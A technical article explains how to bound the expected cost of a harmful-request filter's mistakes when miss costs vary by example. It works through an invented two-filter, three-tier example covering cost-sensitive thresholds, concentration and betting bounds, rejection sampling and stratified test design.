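# Statistical guarantees for evaluating harmful-request filters when the cost of a mistake varies by example

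## What is being guaranteed when a filter's mistakes differ in cost?

Companies that run AI systems usually place a filter between the user and the model. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here harmful and harmless requests. It blocks the requests it classifies as harmful and passes the rest. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful request that the filter passes, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless request that it blocks. A provider tests the filter on a sample of requests to draw conclusions about future ones. Statistical theory supports these conclusions with bounds that hold with a stated probability under stated assumptions.

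Most textbook statistical guarantees bound the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. The error rate is rarely the quantity of interest for a filter, because every mistake counts equally in it. A false alarm annoys a user, while a miss may let through a request for an insulting limerick or for a working weapon design. A provider who cares about harm needs a bound on the average cost of the filter's mistakes, which requires defining cost first.

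### The loss of one decision

Three things describe a request: its text x, its label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a cost c, the harm that follows if the filter gets this particular request wrong. The triple (x, y, c) comes from a probability distribution that nobody knows and that also generates future traffic. Write f(x) = 1 when the filter blocks and f(x) = 0 when it passes. The loss of one decision is c if f(x) differs from y, and zero if they agree. The expected cost of the filter is the average of that loss over the distribution:

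R(f) = E[ C · 1{f(X) ≠ Y} ]

Here E is the average, capital letters mark quantities that vary from request to request, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The symbol c is the cost of a miss if the request is harmful and the cost of a false alarm if it is harmless. *Regression Level Set Estimation Via Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Scott and Davenport, 2007) gives the formula in this form.

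How much R(f) differs from the error rate depends on how C is allowed to vary. If every mistake costs 1, R(f) is the error rate. If every miss has one fixed cost and every false alarm another, the costs depend only on the class, as most early research on cost-sensitive classification assumed. If each request has its own cost, the costs depend on the example. Hepburn, McConville and colleagues (2018) point out in *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs* that class-level costs are a special case of example-level costs, and they attribute the small amount of work on the general case to the difficulty of getting reliable cost figures. Finance is the exception, because the cost can often be read from the transaction. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015) note in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* that missing a fraudulent card payment can cost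 from a few euros to thousands, depending on the payment and the card holder.

The definition sets the cost of a correct decision at zero. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises a well-known table of loan costs that does the same. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults and 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid. But the 5 is money lost and the 1 is profit forgone, so the two are measured from different baselines. Elkan constructs two groups of customers whose effects on the bank's assets differ by 8, while the table puts the difference at 6. For a filter, setting correct decisions at zero means that R(f) measures how much worse it does than a faultless one. Two filters facing the same traffic can be compared on that scale, because any change of baseline adds the same amount to both. Comparing results from January and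 June is riskier if the mix of requests has shifted, because that amount may differ.

### When blocking is the cheaper act

Suppose that the miss cost c of a request is available at the moment of decision, that a false alarm costs 1, and that p is the probability that a request with this text is harmful. Blocking does damage only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · 1. Passing does damage only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p · c. Blocking is cheaper when 1 − p < p · c, which rearranges to

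p > 1/(1 + c).

Elkan derived the rule for any two-by-two table of costs. In the notation of Hepburn and colleagues, who let the table vary from one example to the next, the threshold is (c₁₀ − c₀₀)/(c₁₀ − c₁₁ + c₀₁ − c₀₀), where cᵢⱼ is the cost of predicting class i when the truth is class j. Setting c₁₀ = 1, c₀₁ = c and c₀₀ = c₁₁ = 0 gives 1/(1 + c) again.

The threshold falls quickly as the cost rises. It is 50% with c = 1, the cut-off that an ordinary classifier uses, 9.1% with c = 10, about 0.1% with c = 1,000, and about one in a million with c = 1,000,000. So blocking a request that is almost certainly harmless often has the lowest expected cost. Elkan's example is a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 in customer annoyance if it was not. With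 these figures, refusing becomes the better choice at a fraud probability of about 15% for a $100 payment and about 4% for a $1,000 payment.

A provider who follows the threshold accepts up to c false alarms to prevent one miss. At the highest cost above, the provider would block up to a million harmless requests to stop one extreme request. The rule follows from that cost, but whether anyone can defend a cost that high is a separate question.

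The rule also needs p to be the actual probability of harm, and a filter's score often is not. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that tend to rank examples correctly but estimate probabilities too close to 0 and 1. He advises choosing the threshold empirically instead of using the one the formula gives. A filter provider can do this with a calibration set, which is labelled data held out for choosing a threshold or other setting, but choosing the threshold from data affects which guarantees still apply.

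#### When the cost is unknown at decision time

A filter for an AI system usually has the text and little else. The same question about a toxin may come from a pharmacology student or from someone with a laboratory and a target, and the miss cost differs enormously between them. Scott (2011), in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, covers this situation by letting the cost remain random even after the text is fixed. The best rule then compares two averages over all requests that share the text x:

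block when E[ C · 1{Y = 1} | x ] > E[ C · 1{Y = 0} | x ].

The left side is the expected miss cost given the request, and the right side is the expected false-alarm cost. If a false alarm costs 1, the right side is 1 − p. The left side is p · m(x), where m(x) is the mean miss cost among harmful requests with that text. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + m(x)), the same formula as before with a mean in place of a known cost.

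Using the mean matters a great deal when costs are lopsided. Suppose a request has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and blocking a harmless request costs 1. If the request is harmful, passing it costs 10 in 90% of cases, 1,000 in 9.9% and 1,000,000 in the remaining 0.1%. A threshold based on the typical cost of 10 would be 9.1%, so the filter would pass the request. But the mean cost is 1,108, so passing costs 0.001 × 1,108 = 1.108 on average, while blocking costs 0.999. Blocking is slightly better, but only because of an outcome that occurs once in a million such requests.

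In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) identify two obstacles to estimating m(x). Costs and probabilities are generally not independent, and the examples with recorded costs are not representative of all examples. The second problem is severe for a provider that learns the cost of a miss only if the miss later comes to light. It is known as sample selection bias, and Zadrozny and Elkan take their correction for it from econometrics.

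### Two filters and three tiers of harm

The example used throughout has invented figures. A service receives 1 million requests a day. Its prevalence, the share of requests that are harmful, is 0.1%, or 1,000 requests a day. Of these, 900 are minor (a miss costs 10), 99 are serious (1,000) and one is extreme (1,000,000). A false alarm costs 1. The provider is choosing between filter A and filter B, which make different mistakes.

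| Tier | Share of harmful requests | Miss cost | Share × cost | A misses | A's cost | B misses | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | 10 | 9 | 5% | 0.45 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Serious | 9.9% | 1,000 | 99 | 2% | 1.98 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10.00 | 5% | 50.00 |
| All | 100% | | 1,108 | 4.7% | 12.43 | 1.9% | 51.17 |

The column "Share × cost" gives each tier's contribution to the expected cost per harmful request if the service passed everything. Multiplying each contribution by the filter's miss rate in that tier and summing over tiers gives the filter's expected cost of misses per harmful request.

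The miss rate, which counts each harmful request once, is 0.90 × 5% + 0.099 × 2% + 0.001 × 1% = 4.7% for A and 0.90 × 2% + 0.099 × 1% + 0.001 × 5% = 1.9% for B. By that measure, B is more than twice as good. But the expected cost is 12.43 for A and 51.17 for B, so B does about four times as much harm. Each day, A passes 47 harmful requests and B passes 19, but A passes an extreme one about every 100 days and B about every 20.

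Extreme requests account for 10 of A's cost of 12.43, or about 80%, although only one in roughly 4,700 of A's misses is extreme. For B, the share is 98%. Nearly all of the expected cost that a bound must capture therefore comes from events that a test will seldom contain, which makes the number of test examples the pressing practical issue.

A cost such as 12.43 is easier to interpret as a fraction of the cost of having no filter. This fraction, the cost-weighted miss rate, is the expected cost of misses divided by the expected cost if every harmful request passed. It is 12.43/1,108 = 1.1% for A and 51.17/1,108 = 4.6% for B. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues describe a similar measure from earlier work, a normalised cost that divides a classifier's total cost by the cost of misclassifying every example, false alarms included.

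The cost-weighted miss rate is also the ordinary miss rate on a distribution in which each example is weighted in proportion to its cost. Minimising expected cost is equivalent to minimising the plain error rate on that distribution, an equivalence that Scott and Davenport use to turn cost-sensitive problems into ordinary ones. The reweighting raises the extreme tier from 0.1% of harmful requests to 90% and lowers the minor tier from 90% to less than 1%, so filter B's 5% miss rate on extreme requests almost entirely determines its cost-weighted miss rate.

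### Why the usual scores can pick the wrong filter

Class-level costs do not fix the problem with the plain miss rate. Suppose the provider assigns every miss the correct average cost of 1,108. Filter A's cost is then 0.047 × 1,108, or about 52, and filter B's is about 21. This ranking is still wrong, because a single cost for all misses ignores which requests each filter lets through.

Drummond and Holte (2006) describe accuracy, or its complement, the error rate, as the traditional default for judging classifiers in machine learning research, and the area under the ROC curve as a more recent alternative. Both have problems here. Computing them requires a false-alarm rate, so for this comparison only, we assume that each filter blocks 1% of harmless requests, or 9,990 false alarms a day.

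Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is then 98.996% for A and 98.999% for B. The gap is tiny and favours the more harmful filter. A filter that passes everything is more accurate than both, at 99.9%, because 99.9% of requests are harmless. Its misses cost 1,108,000 a day, compared with 12,430 for A's.

F1, a popular score for rare classes, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks). The filter that passes everything has zero recall, so its F1 is zero. But F1 is still higher for B than for A, 0.164 to 0.160, because recall gives every harmful request equal weight.

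The ROC curve plots the share of harmful requests blocked against the share of harmless requests blocked as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. One in a thousand harmful requests is extreme, so the extreme requests can change this area by at most 0.001. A filter could score every extreme request below every harmless one and still reach an area of 0.999. Any threshold that let some harmless requests through would then let all the extreme ones through, at an average cost of at least 1,000 per harmful request.

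These cases are constructed, and the usual scores don't always mislead. If one filter had the lowest miss rate in every tier and no more false alarms than the others, every measure above would rank it first or tied for first. The rankings can conflict when one filter misses fewer requests in some tiers but more in others. Evidence from real data suggests that such conflicts occur, though not always among the best performers. Correa Bahnsen's doctoral thesis, *Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2015), compared many algorithms on data from fraud detection, credit scoring, customer retention and direct marketing. It ranked them by F1 and by savings, which is the reduction in cost relative to the cheaper of the two policies that assign every example to the same class. The same two algorithms came top on both measures, but the rankings diverged further down, and their overall correlation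 was 65%. In a separate comparison of variants of logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, the best models by F1 were not the best by savings. These costs were financial and mostly varied much less than the range from 10 to 1,000,000 in the example, so the results are little guide to how large the disagreement could be for a harmful-request filter.

### What a guarantee consists of

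The 12.43 and 51.17 above are true expected costs, which we can compute only because the example specifies the whole distribution. A real provider can only compute the average cost on a sample, and that average may be misleading. If filter A's test sample happened to include no missed extreme requests, its average cost would probably be near 2.43, the amount the other two tiers contribute. A guarantee has to account for the difference between the average cost on the sample and the filter's true expected cost.

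Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives the standard form of a guarantee on error rates: with probability 1 − δ over an i.i.d. draw of a sample, the future error rate is at most some function of δ and the error rate on that sample. In his example, a rule for predicting rain is wrong on 38 days out of 100, and an exact calculation puts its true error rate between 30% and 47% at 90% confidence. A guarantee on a filter's expected cost has the same form. For instance, with 95% confidence, filter A's expected cost is at most 20 per harmful request, provided that the test requests are i.i.d. draws from the traffic it will face.

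The bound is the number, here 20. It limits an average over many requests and leaves open how bad any single miss may be.

The confidence level, 1 − δ, is the probability that the stated bound is true, taken over the random draw of the sample. At 95% confidence, if the provider repeatedly drew a fresh sample and computed a new bound, at least 95% of those bounds would be true in the long run. The rest would be too low, and the provider could not tell from the calculation which ones they were. The 95% describes this procedure. It does not mean that the filter behaves acceptably on 95% of requests or that it is safe on 95% of days.

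The assumption is that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that its examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the same as in deployment. Independence fails if forty of the test requests are rewordings of a single prompt, since they then carry much less information than forty separate requests. The test and deployment distributions differ if the test prompts come from a hired team and the real ones come from the public. For expected cost, the assumption applies to the whole triple, so the sample must represent the costs as faithfully as the texts. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his model that nobody can verify, and he insists that whether it holds must be judged for each application. Even his weather example satisfies it only roughly, because one day's weather resembles the next.

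Which filter the guarantee covers depends on how the provider chose it. A test-set bound covers one filter that was fixed before anyone saw the test data. A bound for a chosen setting covers a threshold or prompt that the provider picked from a list of candidates using the calibration set. A generalisation bound holds at once for every classifier in a class, such as every setting of a network's weights, so it covers whichever one training selects from the same data. Langford similarly separates test bounds from train bounds by whether the examples used for evaluation also helped to choose the classifier. A search through many candidates tends to find some that did well on that sample by luck. A bound that allows for this is generally looser than a bound for a single filter tested on equally many fresh examples.

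## How many test examples does a bound on expected cost need?

The simplest of these guarantees is the test-set bound. To compute one, the provider draws harmful requests at random and records which ones the filter passes. We assume that the draws are i.i.d., that every label is correct, and that reviewers can assign each request a miss cost between 0 and C_max, which is 1,000,000 in the running example. A bound on the miss rate then takes a few hundred or a few thousand harmful requests. A useful bound on expected cost takes several hundred thousand, or billions with the simplest formula.

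### Bounding the miss rate

The filter either blocks or passes each harmful request, so the number of misses in n independent draws follows the binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound (1934) uses that distribution directly. If the test shows x misses, the bound is the largest miss rate at which x or fewer misses would still have a probability of at least δ. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) gives the one-sided bound as the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x), which any statistical package can compute. The bound holds at the stated confidence for every sample size, with no large-sample approximation.

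The formula is simplest if the test shows no misses. A filter with miss rate α blocks all n harmful requests with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The provider can rule out that miss rate, and every higher one, once this probability is at most δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses at most 1% of harmful requests, a provider needs to test it on 299 harmful requests and see no misses. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. In general, a limit of α requires about 3/α requests if the filter misses none of them. If it misses one, the 1% limit requires 473 requests.

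Suppose the provider tests both filters on 1,000 random harmful requests and each misses the expected number, 47 for A and 19 for B. The Clopper–Pearson upper bounds on the miss rate are about 6.0% for A and 2.8% for B. Both bounds are correct, but B has the lower one even though it is the more harmful filter.

The same method works for false alarms. Each one costs 1, so their expected cost per harmless request is the false-alarm rate. Harmless requests are plentiful, so this cost is easier to bound than the cost of misses.

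### What the cost range alone can support

A miss costs at most C_max, so multiplying an upper bound on the miss rate by C_max gives an upper bound on the expected cost per harmful request. If a filter misses none of 299 harmful requests, the bound on its miss rate is 1%. With a C_max of 1,000,000, the bound on expected cost is then 10,000 per harmful request, about nine times the expected cost of having no filter, which is 1,108.

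No method that relies only on the cost range can improve on this conversion after a test without misses. Imagine a filter that misses a request costing 1,000,000 with probability q at each draw and never misses anything else. Its expected cost is q · C_max, and it gets through n draws without a miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If that probability is above δ, a method that reported less than q · C_max after such a test would be wrong too often. The lowest bound that any valid method can report is therefore

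C_max · (1 − δ^(1/n)), or about 3 · C_max / n at 95% confidence.

With 1,000 harmful requests, the bound on expected cost is 2,991, nearly three times the cost of having no filter. To lower the bound to 10, the provider must test the filter on about 300,000 harmful requests and find no misses.

The provider can lower these figures only with more information. For example, it might know something about the variance of the costs, or know how common each tier is and sample the tiers separately.

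### Range and variance

Real tests contain misses with different costs, so the provider needs a bound that uses the observed average. Let Z be the cost of the filter's decision on a random harmful request: c if the filter passes the request and 0 if it blocks it. Let μ be the true mean of Z, which is 12.43 for filter A, and let Z̄ be the average of Z over the n test requests. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states the standard bounds for losses between 0 and 1. Multiplying them by C_max converts them to bounds on cost.

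Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, requires only independent draws and a known cost range. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ Z̄ + C_max · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The term added to Z̄ is the margin. To bring it down to t, the provider needs n = C_max² · ln(1/δ) / (2t²) harmful requests. For a margin of 10 at 95% confidence, that is 10¹² × 3.0 / 200, or about 15 billion. At the example's rate of 1,000 harmful requests a day, collecting them would take about 41,000 years.

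Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it also has to cover the most variable distribution that fits the range, in which half of all harmful requests cost 1,000,000 and the other half cost nothing. No real filter resembles this. Bernstein's inequality replaces the worst case with the actual variance V of the costs. In the version that Maurer and Pontil derive from a related inequality of Bennett's, it reads

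μ ≤ Z̄ + √( 2V · ln(1/δ) / n ) + C_max · ln(1/δ) / (3n).

The largest possible variance in the range is C_max²/4, and putting that value into the square root gives Hoeffding's margin again. Filter A's variance is about 10 million, 25,000 times smaller than the maximum of 250 billion, so the square-root term alone would need 25,000 times fewer examples than Hoeffding's inequality, or about 600,000. The last term brings the total to about 800,000, a little over two years of harmful traffic.

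In a large test, variance affects the bound more than range does, because the range is divided by n and the standard deviation only by √n. But the two are linked in the example, because the extreme requests that set the range also produce nearly all the variance. Filter A misses an extreme request with probability 0.00001 per harmful request, which adds 0.00001 × 1,000,000² = 10 million to the variance. All its other misses together add less than 2,000. Filter B misses extreme requests five times as often, so its variance is five times as large, and the same margin requires about 3.2 million harmful requests.

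Bernstein's inequality is hard to use in practice because nobody knows V. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) calls it an "oracle" benchmark for that reason. Here V depends almost entirely on how often the filter misses extreme requests, which is what the provider runs the test to find out. The inequality also holds with an upper limit on V, but a cautious limit increases the number of test examples needed. If the provider knows only that one harmful request in a thousand is extreme, it can say that V is at most about 1 billion, and it then needs 60 million harmful requests.

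#### Estimating the variance from the same test

Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V_n instead:

μ ≤ Z̄ + √( 2V_n · ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 · C_max · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The empirical Bernstein bound, like Hoeffding's inequality, requires independent draws and a known range. The proof first bounds how far the true standard deviation can exceed the sample's, then substitutes that bound into Bernstein's inequality. Each step may fail with probability at most δ/2, which is why the formula contains ln(2/δ). The final term is larger than in Bernstein's inequality because the sample variance may be too low.

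For filter A, a margin of 10 requires about 2.1 million harmful requests if the sample variance matches the true variance. Even if the filter misses nothing and the sample variance is zero, the bound's final term alone requires about 860,000. With 1,000 harmful requests and no extreme miss among them, the margin is about 8,600. A margin that wide is useless for choosing a filter, but it correctly reflects how little the test has established about extreme requests.

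### Tighter bounds from betting and reweighting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build bounds from an imaginary game. Scale the costs so that C_max is 1, choose a candidate value m for the expected cost, and start with a capital of 1. Before each test result, a statistician bets that the cost will come in below m. A result of X then multiplies the capital by

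1 + λ(m − X),

where λ is the size of the bet. It may depend on earlier results, and it must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − m) so that the capital never becomes negative. If the true expected cost is m, the game is fair, and the capital stays the same on average however cleverly the statistician bets. A theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the probability that the capital in such a game ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. At 95% confidence, the statistician therefore rejects any m for which the capital reaches 20. The values that remain form the confidence set, and the largest of them is the upper bound.

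For a test without misses, betting the maximum every time gives the same result as the zero-miss formula. Each blocked request multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − m). With m = 1%, the capital after 299 blocked requests is 0.99⁻²⁹⁹, or 20.2, just enough to reject a value of 1%. Betting the maximum is reckless, however, because one miss at the full cost permanently reduces the capital to zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend capped bets in inverse proportion to the standard deviation estimated from earlier results. The bets are larger when the costs vary little, so the bound adapts to the variance without the provider having to know it.

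Betting also works without full independence, as long as the costs lie in a known range and the expected cost of the next result, given all earlier ones, stays constant. That second condition fails when a test set contains many rewordings of one prompt, because a miss on the first wording raises the expected cost of the next. A more useful advantage is that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give versions that stay valid if the provider checks the result after every request and stops at any point. Clopper–Pearson, Hoeffding and the empirical Bernstein bound above hold for a sample size fixed in advance, so a provider who keeps adding requests until one of these bounds looks good enough loses the stated confidence.

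Another recent method extends Clopper–Pearson to costs. The statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test's validity was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. To compute the upper bound, the provider adds one imaginary result with cost C_max to the test results. It then gives all n + 1 results random weights that sum to 1, with every combination of weights equally likely, and takes the weighted average. The 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of that average over many repetitions of the weighting. Abraham's software computes this percentile directly, in under a millisecond. If every miss has the same cost, this bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound.

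The imaginary result represents an extreme miss that the test may have been too small to include. Because of it, the bound is still near 3,000 after 1,000 harmful requests with no extreme misses. No valid method could give a much lower bound. For a margin of 10, testing filter A takes about 600,000 harmful requests, assuming the sample contains the six extreme misses expected in that number.

| Bound | What it requires besides independent draws | Margin for A, 1,000 harmful requests, no extreme miss | Harmful requests for a margin of 10 |
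|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Cost range | 38,700 | 15 billion |
| Bernstein | Cost range and true variance | 1,240 | 800,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Cost range | 8,600 | 2.1 million |
| Gaffke | Cost range | 2,990 | 600,000 |

The last column assumes that the test results match filter A's true rates. With 1,000 harmful requests, every margin exceeds 1,108, the cost of having no filter, even for the provider who knows the variance.

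Published comparisons show similar results, although none uses costs as lopsided as these. Abraham compared nine intervals for a quantity that takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1, with samples of 5, 10 and 30. With samples of 30, the average width was 0.268 for Gaffke, 0.323 for betting, 0.470 for Hoeffding and 0.847 for empirical Bernstein. Empirical Bernstein can therefore give wider intervals than Hoeffding in a small sample, where its final term dominates. It does better than Hoeffding when the sample is large and the variance is a small fraction of the maximum.

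The choice of method matters in large samples too. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the width of their improved empirical Bernstein interval becomes proportional to the true standard deviation, like that of the usual normal interval. At 95% confidence, however, it is about 1.4 times as wide, and since width shrinks with √n, the provider needs nearly twice as many examples to get the same width. Ming and colleagues prove that the Gaffke interval is as narrow as the normal one in the limit. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) achieves the same for betting, while keeping the weaker assumption about dependence. In its simulations, the new betting interval is about as narrow as Gaffke's. A provider with independent test requests can use either. Neither can go below the lower limit of about 3 · C_max/n, so the remaining gains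 from better formulas are small compared with the gap between 1,000 examples and 600,000.

### Turning costs into error counts

Because the cost-weighted miss rate is an ordinary miss rate on a reweighted distribution, the provider can also bound it by counting errors. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe set out the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (2003), where they wanted to train cost-sensitive classifiers with ordinary learning algorithms. Their identity works equally well for testing. Write P(r) for the probability of drawing harmful request r, c(r) for its miss cost and E[C] for the mean miss cost. Then

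μ = Σ P(r) · c(r) · 1{filter passes r} = E[C] · Σ [ P(r) · c(r) / E[C] ] · 1{filter passes r}.

The terms in square brackets are the reweighted probabilities, so the last sum is the cost-weighted miss rate.

To apply the identity, the provider needs draws from the reweighted distribution. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe obtain them by rejection sampling. They draw a request in the usual way, keep it with probability c/C_max, and otherwise discard it. In the example, the provider keeps every extreme request, one serious request in 1,000 and one minor request in 100,000. Each draw adds at most one request to the sample, so the kept requests are still independent draws. Copying high-cost requests would also change the proportions, but the copies would add no information, and a bound computed by counting them as separate examples would be invalid.

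The provider can now ignore costs and count misses. If the filter blocks all 299 kept requests, its cost-weighted miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so its expected cost is at most 11.08 per harmful request. Filter A's true rate is slightly above 1%, so it would pass this test only about 3% of the time. If it missed 8 of 713 kept requests, which matches its true rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 2.0%, or an expected cost of about 22 per harmful request.

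These sample sizes include only the requests that rejection sampling keeps. The share it keeps is E[C]/C_max, here 1,108/1,000,000, or 0.11%. Keeping 299 requests therefore means drawing about 270,000 harmful ones, and keeping 713 means drawing about 640,000. These totals are close to what the Gaffke bound requires, because rejection sampling can't create extreme requests that weren't in the traffic. The provider still has to find and grade every harmful request, but it saves some work by running the filter only on those it keeps.

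Converting back to cost also requires E[C]. If the provider estimates E[C] from the same 270,000 draws, about 270 of which are extreme, the estimate has a standard error of about 5%. The provider then has to allocate part of δ to this error.

#### Effective sample size

Discarding 99.9% of the data seems wasteful, and the provider could instead keep every request and weight it by its cost. Survey statisticians have a standard measure of what such a weighted sample is worth, the effective sample size. With weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

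n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

n_eff equals n when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. For judging cost at the example's true proportions, the formula gives about 1.2 effective requests for every 1,000 random harmful requests drawn, hardly more than the 1.1 that rejection sampling keeps.

The effective sample size is unreliable if the provider computes it from a small sample. About 37% of samples of 1,000 random harmful requests contain no extreme request. In such a sample, the largest weight is 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, and the formula gives an effective size of about 118, a hundred times the true value. The provider can avoid this problem by computing the effective size from known tier shares.

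### What happens in a test of 1,000 requests

A test of 1,000 harmful requests is too small to show reliably which of these two filters has the lower expected cost. Filter B misses an extreme request with probability 0.00005 per harmful request, so it makes no extreme miss in about 95% of such tests. Filter A makes none in 99%. When neither filter makes one, the average cost in the test is typically near 2.43 for A and 1.17 for B. The comparison still varies from test to test because each filter makes only one or two serious misses in the sample. If the filters make their mistakes independently, B looks better in roughly four out of five tests, although its true expected cost is 51.17 and A's is 12.43.

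Testing software for rare faults presents the same difficulty. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, note that a failure affecting one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to appear even once. Both filters' extreme misses are rarer still. Ray and Thakkar prove that a program behaves correctly on whole regions of inputs, then sample only from the rest. On suitable programs, this takes up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. A provider can rarely prove anything comparable about a filter that reads free text, but it can still concentrate its sample where the costly failures are.

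#### Why the usual error bar makes this worse

Many evaluations report an average with an error bar based on the normal distribution. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the average plus 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is the sample standard deviation divided by √n. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. How many draws are needed depends on the distribution. For costs like these, the average is approximately normal only once the test contains a fair number of extreme misses.

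In a typical test of filter B, 1,000 harmful requests produce 18 minor misses, one serious miss and no extreme misses. The average cost is 1.18, the standard error is 1.0, and the upper bound is 2.8, but the true expected cost is 18 times that bound. The standard error gives no protection because, without an extreme miss, both the average and the standard deviation are too low. The nominal 95% bound holds only when the test includes an extreme miss, which happens in about 5% of tests for B and about 1% for A.

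Abraham found failures of this kind in a much milder setting. In his comparison with the values 0, 0.5 and 1, he calculated how often each interval contained the true mean for several thousand distributions. In the worst case, the nominal 95% normal interval and its usual small-sample correction, Student's t, contained the mean only 6% of the time with 5 observations and 31% with 30. Gaffke's interval stayed above 95% throughout. The normal and Student intervals were narrower on average, so they look better if error bars are compared without checking whether they are valid.

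A larger sample improves the bound more slowly than the formula suggests. For filter A and a margin of 10, the normal calculation gives a sample size of about 271,000 harmful requests, even if the provider knows the true variance in advance. A test of that size contains 2.7 extreme misses on average. It contains none about 7% of the time and exactly one about 18% of the time, and in both cases the normal upper bound falls below the true expected cost of 12.43. The bound is therefore true in about 75% of tests, and the provider cannot tell from the error bar when it is false.

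## How can the test be built when harmful requests are rare and labels are incomplete?

A provider can build a much better test by deliberately collecting extreme harmful requests than by sampling harmful requests at random, if it knows how common the extreme ones are in real traffic.

### Testing each tier separately

Because the expected cost is a sum over tiers, the provider can use stratified sampling, testing the filter on a separate sample from each tier. It computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each tier's miss rate, multiplies each bound by the tier's share and miss cost, and adds the results. If each of the three bounds has an error probability of at most δ/3, the probability that at least one is false is at most δ. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs a confidence level of about 98.3%.

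Suppose the filter blocks all 203 extreme requests in the test. The upper bound on that tier's miss rate is then 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/203), or 2.0%. Passing every extreme request would add 1,000 to the average cost per harmful request, so the bound on the tier's contribution is 2.0% of that, or 20. The table adds 1,000 requests from each of the other tiers, with the number of misses expected from filter A.

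| Tier | Requests tested | Misses | Upper bound on miss rate | Share × cost | Bound on contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 | 50 | 6.7% | 9 | 0.6 |
| Serious | 1,000 | 20 | 3.2% | 99 | 3.1 |
| Extreme | 203 | 0 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| All | 2,203 | 70 | | 1,108 | 23.7 |

A bound of 23.7 from 2,203 requests is much tighter than the bound of nearly 3,000 from 1,000 random requests. But it requires Filter A to block all 203 extreme requests, which happens only about 13% of the time because the filter's true miss rate on them is 1%. With two misses, the expected number, the bound rises to about 41.

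If the provider tests 1,000 requests in every tier and sees the expected number of misses, the bound is about 23 for filter A and 69 for filter B. The margin for A is about 10. The best method above needed about 600,000 random harmful requests to reach that margin. The test also ranks the filters correctly, since A misses about 10 extreme requests and B misses about 50.

The provider does not have to divide δ equally among the tiers. Allowing 4% for the extreme tier and 0.5% for each of the others lowers the total in the table from 23.7 to about 20. The provider has to fix the division before seeing the results.

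These savings depend on the tier shares, which the tier tests don't measure. If 0.2% of harmful requests are extreme instead of 0.1%, the extreme tier's contribution doubles from 20 to 40. The provider can estimate the shares from a random sample of harmful requests, but even if a sample of 10,000 contains only ten extreme requests, the upper limit on their share is 0.17% at 95% confidence. That limit also uses up part of δ.

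The collected requests must also resemble real ones. At one extreme request a day, collecting 203 from traffic would take almost seven months, even if the provider recognised every one. If the provider makes up the shortfall with prompts written by its own staff, the bound applies to prompts like those. Requests that an earlier filter blocked are a worse source, because a filter has already caught them.

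### When test prompts share a template

People who write test prompts often produce many versions of each idea. Suppose the 203 extreme prompts are 29 scenarios in seven wordings each, and the filter treats all wordings of a scenario alike. The test then has only 29 independent results. If the filter blocks all of them, the bound on the miss rate is 13%, and the bound on the tier's contribution rises from 20 to about 132.

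Real filters usually fall between this case and full independence. For n prompts in groups of k, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the usual approximation to the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With seven wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 203 prompts give about as much information as 51 independent ones. The provider can use this figure for planning but can't estimate ρ from a test without misses. It is safer to treat each scenario as one observation and record the share of its wordings that the filter missed. That share lies between 0 and 1, so the Gaffke and betting bounds apply if the provider drew the scenarios independently. With no misses, the bound is again 13%.

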